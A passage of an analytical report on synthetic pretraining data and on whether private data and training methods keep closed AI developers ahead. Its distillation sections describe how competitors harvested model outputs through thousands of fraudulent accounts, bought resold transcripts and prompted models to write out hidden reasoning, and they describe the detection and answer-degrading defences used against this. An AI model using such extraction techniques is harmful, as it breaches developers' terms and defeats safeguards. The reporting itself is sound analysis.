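Pleias's software first picks at random the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user, the language, the style and the kind of answer the question should lead to. Here it picks a French pupil with a mistaken belief. A fine-tuned model with 12 billion parameters then reads the passage and writes a question in French that fits these choices, asking when Napoleon built the canal.

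A search then finds the most similar paragraph elsewhere in the collection, perhaps one on the Panama Canal. A second fine-tuned model reads the question and both paragraphs, then writes out its reasoning and an answer, which explains that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, long after Napoleon's death. According to *SYNTH* (2025), the company's announcement of the dataset, this model has to reason as if it did not already know the answer. The training text contains the question, the reasoning and the answer but not the two paragraphs, so the new model has to learn the facts.

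The software does this 100 times for every passage, with new constraints each time. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything confidently. Other pipelines turn the same articles into translations, multiple-choice questions, and answers with citations. The source passages contain about 80 million tokens, and SYNTH contains almost 80 billion, about a thousand times as many.

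### How much the text helps

Microsoft's phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, matched much larger models after training mostly on synthetic textbooks, but later Phi models included web text again.

The largest reported gains come from BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The BeyondWeb model matched the final accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, a public web dataset, after 23.2 billion tokens, or 7.7 times faster. It matched a model trained with Nvidia's public synthetic data after 66.2 billion tokens, or 2.7 times faster. After all 180 billion tokens, average accuracy on 14 tests was 63.7% with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with Nvidia's data and 56.6% with RedPajama.

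The 7.7 figure reflects differences in source text as well as rewriting, because RedPajama has had little filtering, while BeyondWeb starts from a carefully selected part of another web collection. A smaller test in the same paper separates the two effects. A 1-billion-parameter model trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5%. One trained once on that text and once on a rephrased version scored 49.2%, so rewriting added 3.7 points with the same source.

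The 7.7-fold speed-up also excludes the computation used for rewriting. Tramel estimates that with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, generation and training together took 17% of the computation that RedPajama required, a reduction of about 5.8-fold. With a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, the reduction would be 6.9-fold.

Using a smaller rewriter loses little quality. In Maini and colleagues' tests, models trained on text from rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Among four rewriters from different developers, the one with the lowest test scores produced the most useful text.

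In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower threshold. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The average score was 15.3 out of 100 when a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages as mathematical word problems, 14.8 when a 27-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, and 13.8 with the best ordinary web text. The format of the rewritten text mattered more than the size of the rewriter. Tables, question lists and tutorials all beat web text, but most plainer rewrites did not.

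Some of this advantage may come from the format of the tests, since many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, as does much of the synthetic text. On two tests of everyday common sense, the models trained partly on synthetic text did worse than those trained on web text alone.

SYNTH's results depend heavily on what it is compared with. *It's All Training* compares models with 594 million parameters that differ only in their data. The SYNTH model beat two others, trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDF files, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open questions, even though the other two had received extra training in how to answer such questions. Yet in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below the 13.8 of the best web text. The two studies differed in their web text, length of training and form of test. Pleias's own models also do badly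 on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect with so few sources. SYNTH therefore looks like an efficient way to teach a small model a chosen body of knowledge, but a weak substitute for the web.

### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

In the BeyondWeb and SYNTH experiments, the models that wrote the synthetic text had already trained on a great deal of other text, which may account for some of the gain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) largely removed this advantage in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a study from Apple and Stanford. They trained a model on a fixed collection of documents, then found pairs of related documents in the collection and trained the model to write the second of each pair when given the first. The model then wrote new documents from the originals, and they trained a fresh model on both the original and new documents.

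The table compares three ways of using the same number of training tokens: repeating the human text 20 times, replacing some of the repetition with synthetic text, and using far more human text. The scores are average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Model size | Distinct human tokens | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens | Repetition only | With synthetic text | With far more human text |
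|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 250 billion | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Synthetic text closed 42% of the gap in the first row, 49% in the second and 58% in the third. At a trillion tokens, the gains are only about one percentage point. The baseline is also weak, since few developers would train on the same text 20 times if they could find more. The comparison counts only training tokens and leaves out the cost of producing the synthetic ones.

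Synthetic documents are not always faithful to their sources. The writer of one forum post about coffee houses in San Diego complained that the staff of Café Lestat could not make excellent espresso, but a synthetic version of the post called the café a stand-out. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smallest experiment and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

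Moonshot tested how to use rephrased text when it developed Kimi K2. According to Tramel, one pass over ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as ten passes over a single rephrasing. Maini and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of rephrasing text in one fixed style levelled off during long training runs, while a mixture of styles kept helping.

Even varied synthetic text eventually reaches a limit. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* reports that, for mathematics, the gains from synthetic text started to shrink at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance after a trillion tokens, and one with 3 billion needed four trillion.

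### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models over several generations. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and the outputs become more and more alike. In the best-known experiments, published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues replaced the old data with new model output in every generation.

Training each model only on the previous model's output can erase rare facts. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If the first model generates 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any later one. After five generations, the chance that sampling alone has erased the fact is about 73%. Real models also tend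 to favour common phrasings, which speeds up the loss.

Human text prevents this by putting the rare material back in every generation. Filtering removes errors before the next model can learn them, but it cannot restore what the generator left out. Pleias found that discarding poor reasoning generally improved its models, even though it left less text to train on.

However, a filter that rewards uniformity can make the resulting models worse. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to write mathematical problems with solutions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the format every time, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 produced a complete solution in only 68% of cases. But over three-quarters of a larger sample from Qwen 3 began exactly the same way, and models trained on SmolLM2's messier text performed better.

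The risk also depends on the kind of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found signs of collapse in models trained on mixtures that included generated textbooks. It found no such signs with rephrased documents, probably because each one keeps the content of a human-written source.

Studies disagree about the best proportion of synthetic text. Tramel cites one large study in which a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text sped up training by five to ten times. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Adding web text to purely synthetic data improved their scores for all four formats, by 2 points for tutorials but only 0.1 for mathematical problems.

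### Why sparse models may need more distinct text

Sparse models gain more from additional distinct text than dense models do, because repetition harms them sooner. People often say that a dense model can be trained on the same text about four times without harm, and a sparse model only about twice. These two figures have very different origins.

The figure of four comes from experiments published in 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained dense models on web text and found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text. The figure of two appears in Tramel's lecture, which attributes it to "practitioner experience" and cites no paper. A later slide puts it next to the figure for dense models and the reference to Muennighoff and colleagues, so a reader could easily mistake it for their result.

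In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion, and varied how often they repeated the text. Dense models got slightly worse at eight passes and sparse ones at four. Sparse models therefore tolerate about half as much repetition, as practitioners said, but both limits are twice the usual figures. The sparse models also started out better, and were still ahead of the dense models at 16 passes but behind at 32.

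The harm from repetition depended on total rather than active parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as sparse models with 158 million and 244 million in total, although the sparse models used only 80 million per token. This may be partly because the router settles early in training, so each expert receives much the same small share of the text in every pass and can memorise it.

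Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a partial remedy. With enough dropout, Jha and colleagues' sparse models still outperformed dense ones even after 64 passes over the text. But dropout made the sparse models worse when the text was repeated only a few times, and no remedy worked as well as new text.

It is less clear whether sparse models also need more text. A common rule for dense models is 20 training tokens per parameter. For Kimi K3, that gives 2.1 trillion tokens based on active parameters and 56 trillion based on total parameters. Tramel argues for using total parameters, citing two studies from 2025, and puts the supply of filtered web text at about 15 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3 would then take almost four passes over all of it. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* recommends increasing data in line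 with active parameters, in which case one pass over part of that text would be enough. Developers often train for longer than the rule suggests, because a better small model saves money every time somebody uses it.

Rephrasing only helps here if a sparse model learns from a new version of a document as it would from new text. Moonshot's result with Kimi K2, which is sparse, suggests that it does, at least in part. Pleias also trained a sparse model on SYNTH, with 13.2 billion total and 1.05 billion active parameters. It reached the same prediction error as the 594-million-parameter dense model with 32% as many tokens. It does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token, so it used about 43% less computation. The model was trained on less than one full pass of SYNTH, but that text covers the same few articles over and over, so expanding a source a thousandfold evidently does not have the same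 effect as repeating it a thousand times. None of these studies tested this directly by training dense and sparse models on the same text, repeated in one run and rephrased in another.

### What a trillion tokens costs

Sparse models also make synthetic text cheaper to produce, because nobody is waiting for the answer and the developer can use very large batches.

At $0.40 per million output tokens, the cautious estimate for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s given earlier, a trillion tokens cost $400,000. This covers only the writing of text that the developer keeps. The generator also has to read its sources and instructions, and another model may have to check the results. The full cost is

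corpus cost = tokens kept × (writing + reading + checking cost per token) ÷ share kept

The table assumes that the generator reads one token for every token it writes, and that a checker of the same size reads all the output. Reading costs 8.5 cents per million tokens, the figure from the LMSYS test.

| Cost of a trillion usable tokens | Developer keeps everything | Developer keeps one token in ten |
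|---|---|---|
| Writing | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Reading sources and instructions | $85,000 | $850,000 |
| Checking | $85,000 | $850,000 |
| Total | $570,000 | $5,700,000 |

If nine in ten generated tokens are discarded, the cost of every item rises tenfold, and the total slightly exceeds the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for training DeepSeek-V3. Rephrasing is unlikely to waste this much because most outputs are usable, but the rate is realistic for hard problems that the generator solves once in ten attempts. At one success in a hundred, a trillion usable tokens would cost $57 million.

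Even $570,000 overestimates the cost of rephrasing, because a small model can do the work. Niklaus and colleagues list the GPU time for four public datasets, including their own, FinePhrase. The last column assumes $2 per GPU-hour.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | $0.06 |
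| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | $0.10 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over $0.80 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | $1.76 |

A trillion tokens cost about $60,000 at FinePhrase's rate and $1.76 million at REWIRE's. Niklaus and colleagues found FinePhrase more useful, so REWIRE's higher cost brought no benefit. The savings from large sparse generators therefore matter mainly for problems and simulated work, where the generator's ability limits what it can produce. For rephrasing, a small dense model is even cheaper than a large sparse one.

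Generation is also cheap relative to training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, and generation about two. If a model trains once on each synthetic token, the ratio is

generation ÷ training = generator's active parameters ÷ (3 × trained model's active parameters × share kept)

If the developer keeps all the text that a 3-billion-parameter rewriter produces, generating it takes 2.7% as much arithmetic as training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, on it. If the generator is as large as the trained model and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 3.3 times as much arithmetic as training. The difference in dollars would probably be larger, because GPUs do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

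Small models show the same tendency in actual GPU time. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the data took 26.7% of the total for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

The search for a good recipe may be the largest cost. Pleias reports using 20,000 H100-hours for the first version of the whole SYNTH project, of which the final training runs took fewer than 1,000. If generating the text took the 4,000 hours in the table, about 15,000 went to experiments and other work, nearly four times as many. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens in their study, and the dataset they recommend contains 486 billion.

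Larger tests cost far more. A single training run of the 6-billion-parameter model in Yang and colleagues' study took 265,000 chip-hours on Google's TPU v5p. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, that is $530,000, and the comparison needed three such runs, for a total of $1.59 million. The same money would buy almost three trillion synthetic tokens at $0.57 per million. A rival that knew the recipe could skip most of these tests, so it matters whether a developer can keep its methods private.

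## Whether private data and training methods slow commoditisation

Private data and training methods probably delay commoditisation by months rather than preventing it. On most public tests, the best open-weight models match what the best closed models could do three to six months earlier. On some tests with secret questions, the gap is up to ten months. Competitors narrow the gap by training on the leaders' outputs, and neither contracts nor technical defences have reliably stopped them. A closed developer can still earn a high margin from a short lead, but only while it keeps releasing models that do something customers value and can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

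### The argument for a lasting advantage

The case that secret data and methods protect margins has five steps:

1. Developers publish sparse architectures and competitors copy them, so a better architecture doesn't keep anyone ahead for long.
2. Downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal what text the developer trained it on, or how it made that text.
3. Making good synthetic text takes a strong model, a lot of computing power and many failed trials.
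4. Each generation of models helps make the training data for the next, so a developer that is ahead tends to stay ahead.
5. Customers pay more for the best model, so a lasting lead supports a margin.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. *Model Maker Moats* (Berhane, 2026) comes closest. Berhane thinks that architectures spread easily, that language models write and filter a growing share of pretraining data, and that data is a stronger barrier than algorithms. But Berhane expects competitors to get much of that data from the outputs of the leaders' models, through distillation, and thinks that computing power and the slow work of testing and combining ingredients protect a developer better.

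Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that leading companies will widen their lead by using their own best models for research. *The Bridge and the Moat* (Kyars, 2026) describes a "frontier premium", the high price customers pay for the most capable model available.

### What a downloaded model reveals

Competitors copy architectures. Kimi K2, for example, has the same basic layout as DeepSeek-V3. Berhane compares AI ideas to medicines without patents, which cost a lot to discover and little to copy.

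Developers share data recipes less widely. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This count covers prominent releases rather than all open models, and some developers do publish everything. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its data and training code.

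A developer that releases a model's weights but keeps its training data and methods private can hide how to make the next model, but not what the current one can do. Anyone can run the model on their own GPUs, generate as much text as they like, and read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Western developers already use Chinese open-weight models as teacher models and as sources of synthetic data.

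### Whether good synthetic data needs a leading model

Rephrasing text for training data doesn't require a strong generator model, since small models do it about as well as large ones. Nvidia and Pleias also publish synthetic datasets that anyone can use. A strong generator matters more for hard problems and simulated agent work.

A developer may not need synthetic text. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at the American developer Arcee AI, says the recipe for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 excluded synthetic data. Microsoft reportedly also filtered other models' outputs from the web pages it collected. Nvidia did the opposite with Nemotron 3 Ultra, adding conversations and question-and-answer examples to pretraining. Arcee used rephrased text on a large scale for its Trinity Large model.

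MAI-Thinking-1 is a good counterexample to the claim that everyone needs synthetic data, but a weaker one to the claim that private data matters, because a company can also keep its choice of human-written text secret. Singh puts web text at only 15% of the model's training mixture, compared with about 85% for GPT-3, with more emphasis on code, science and mathematics. Singh's account is second-hand and doesn't compare the model's quality with that of models trained on synthetic text.

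The claim about failed trials has better support. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need trial and error despite copying. Berhane explains why this work is hard to skip. If a new batch of data improves a model's mathematics by 5% but makes its travel plans 10% worse, the developer needs good tests of both, and a sense of which matters more to its customers, to decide whether to keep the data. Large developers have separate teams for each kind of task and accept a change only if it helps overall. No single employee knows all the tests and the reasons behind them, and a competitor can't work them out from the model's answers.

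### Whether a lead renews itself

A developer can use a new model to make training data before anyone else has access to the model. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and they assume a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. During those months the developer can have the model write problems, check answers and simulate agents, while competitors cannot yet distil it.

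Users provide another kind of private data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. In *What I learned this week* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how this could work for coding. A programmer asks for a feature, rejects several attempts and then accepts one. The company that runs the coding tool can then train its own model, rewarding it for producing the accepted version and penalising it for the rejected ones. But the tool may run on a model rented from another developer, in which case the data can help the company compete with that developer.

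Ideas also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes using several times less computing power to train them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, although they move both to and from the leading companies, which pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

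The effect of secret methods is also hard to separate from that of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with far more computing power can run more experiments, train larger models and generate more data, so it could stay ahead even if everyone knew its methods. Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier.

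### What a competitor can learn from outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Closed developers generally sell only the generated text, without these probabilities. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* (2026) describes how well models learn from text alone as surprising, and concludes that no developer that sells access to its model can stay ahead for long.

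A competitor can use a leading model to train its own in three ways. It can collect the leading model's good answers, including commands to other software, and train its own model to reproduce them. It can have the leading model write thousands of new tasks for its own model to practise on. Or it can use the leading model to grade its own model's answers, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

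Buying a model's output to train a competitor costs little compared with developing a leading model. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a competitor might need a trillion tokens, which would cost $25 million at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6 output. A narrower purpose can require much less. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into other models at about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at the same price.

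That experiment also shows what a smaller model fails to learn from a larger one's outputs. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and three dense Qwen models trained on its outputs. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
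| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. A buyer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation had transferred.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a competitor needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of tasks. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on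 some tests. A competitor also still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a capable agent, since imitation alone rarely produces one.

### The accusations of 2026

American developers say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a huge scale. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

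By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

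The amount of data a campaign obtained depends on the length of its exchanges as well as their number. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. The table applies this average to the other campaigns and prices all tokens at $25 per million, so its figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic reported | Implied tokens | Cost at list price |
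|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion | $29,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion | $650,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion | $2.5 million |
| Alibaba (one campaign) | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | $29 million |

Alibaba's total is close to Dwarkesh Patel's guess of a trillion tokens. DeepSeek's total is less than a third of the amount used to distil R1 into other models, so Claude's outputs can't have made up much of DeepSeek's training data unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic.

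Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make a much stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

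The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and K3 was in the news by 23 July. Moonshot therefore had about six weeks at most, enough to improve the last stages of training but not to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the American claims and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

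The accusers are unlikely to have invented the campaigns, although they have a commercial interest and Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers, and other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It is still unknown how much the outputs helped. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI companies depend on distillation.

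### How well the defences work

Developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is especially useful for training competing models. Dwarkesh Patel gives several reasons to doubt that this is enough to stop competitors from catching up. A customer can tell the model to skip its hidden reasoning and work through the problem in the visible answer instead. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using a similar method, asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A competitor can also reconstruct the reasoning by rewarding its own model for any chain of thought that leads to the answer it bought. Much of what makes an agent useful is visible anyway, because the agent edits files and runs commands on the customer's computer.

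Other defences involve looking for suspicious accounts. An ordinary request for a data analysis becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic searches for such patterns, checks identities more strictly and shares information with other companies. The American agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. This makes the collected data less useful, but legitimate customers who look suspicious also get worse answers without knowing it.

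The newest defences may be much more effective. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave about 12 billion tokens, three times as many as it took to distil R1. The defences probably raise costs and slow competitors down, because 12 billion tokens can teach a model far less than a trillion tokens of varied agent work. The remaining data is still enough to pass on some valuable skills.

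A company can also get a model's outputs without going to its developer. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct distillation campaigns relatively easy to stop, but not the purchase of other people's conversations with a model. According to ClawBeat, distillers have bought transcripts from resellers and secretly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude. In both cases real users wrote the prompts, so the traffic looks normal.

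The surest defence is to withhold the model from sale or sell it only to trusted customers, but either choice reduces revenue, and therefore some of the margin the defence is meant to protect.

### What the law protects

In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Data recipes, filters and records of failed experiments can all qualify. California generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, but an employee who takes confidential files can still be sued, so Berhane goes too far in writing that sharing ideas has no legal repercussions there.

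Trade-secret law doesn't prevent a competitor from discovering the same method independently or reverse-engineering a product it obtained lawfully. It therefore lets competitors use anything they can learn from published weights. Distilling a closed model is harder to classify. The developer gives each answer to a customer voluntarily, so no single answer is secret, but a court may object to the way somebody collected millions of them. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of an insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up individual quotes on the website. Evidence that a distiller used fake accounts or stolen credit cards would strengthen a similar claim.

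Contracts offer broader protection in theory. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models. A developer can close an account that breaks these terms, but to collect damages it needs a court with jurisdiction over the company responsible. That is difficult if the company is in China and used somebody else's name. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who buys transcripts second-hand may never have done so.

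Copyright offers developers little help. American law protects only works with a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that writing a prompt alone generally doesn't make someone the author of the output. Much generated text may therefore belong to nobody. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is unsettled. A developer could argue that the weights reflect its creative choices, or that they are a kind of computer program, while an opponent could reply that an automatic process calculated them. If the opponent is right, developers of closed models must rely mostly on secrecy to protect their weights, and developers of open-weight models can't use copyright to enforce their licences.

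Developers who accuse others of copying are also in an awkward position, because they trained their own models on large amounts of other people's text. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. Distillation itself is legitimate, and Anthropic notes that developers regularly distil their own models into cheaper versions.

### How far behind open models are

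If private methods give closed developers an advantage, closed models should outperform open ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag is the average time between the two dates.

Other estimates of how far open models lag use different tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British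 government institute's results on hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further comparisons.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | about 3 months |
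| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Semafor | Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |

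Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months depends on a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open model must have a higher score, the lag is six months. The estimate also leaves out unreleased closed models.

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models are better at familiar tests than at new work, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. But poor hosting may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and these hosts may serve the models less well than the developers would.

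Sources disagree on whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Fast Company Middle East quotes Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, as saying that the closed developers' "moat is shrinking".

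Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up twice as fast in each era of AI as in the one before. Open developers took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is based on only three points, and the last would be six months if the researchers had counted from GPT-5.2 instead.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two. The backward-looking gap, shown in the table, is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Cloutier and colleagues measure the forward-looking gap for past models. It matters more for profits because it determines how long a developer can sell an ability that no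 open model offers.

### Why a steady lag fits both views

Suppose open developers have no good methods of their own and simply copy the leading developer. They spend a month collecting a new model's outputs and three months training on them. Their models will then always be about four months behind, however fast the leader improves.

Now suppose nobody copies, and open developers are behind because they have less computing power and worse methods. If both sides improve at the same rate, the lag is again constant. It can be calculated from the gap in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how well a developer uses it:

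lag in months = 12 × log(gap in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If the gap is tenfold and we take a hypothetical growth rate of ten times a year, the follower lags by 12 months. If distillation makes the follower's computing power count four times as much, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to 4.8 months. A lag of about four months could therefore mean either that private methods don't matter much, or that they matter a great deal but distillation makes up for most of the difference.

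Better defences could help tell these apart. If they really cut distillation by 90% or more, and distillation was what kept open models close, the lag should grow during 2027. If it stays at three or four months, competitors must have other ways to keep up. Raschka's figure from early December came too soon after Anthropic's announcement to settle this, because models released by then could have trained on data collected earlier.

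### What a lead of a few months can earn

A short lead over open-weight models can produce a high gross margin without covering the cost of research. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and spends $300 million on research and training for each one. It sells 20 trillion tokens a month, which cost $1 per million to serve. Customers pay $5 per million until an open-weight model of the same quality appears, and $1.25 afterwards.

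| Lead over open models | Revenue in six months | Gross margin | Profit after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 20% | –$270 million |
| 2 months | $300 million | 60% | –$120 million |
| 4 months | $450 million | 73% | +$30 million |
| 6 months | $600 million | 80% | +$180 million |

Even a two-month lead gives a gross margin of 60%, but the developer needs nearly four months to break even. In practice, customers take time to switch, which extends the period of high prices. The developer can also release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era. At that pace, they would have released about three more models by the time an open one matched Opus 4.5.

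Anthropic's accounts show that a lead can pay for a lot of research. In the first half of 2026, its gross profit of about $13.9 billion was more than twice what it spent on computing for purposes other than serving customers, although it still had a small operating loss. The accounts don't show how much of the gross profit came from the lead rather than from Anthropic's products, reputation or contracts.

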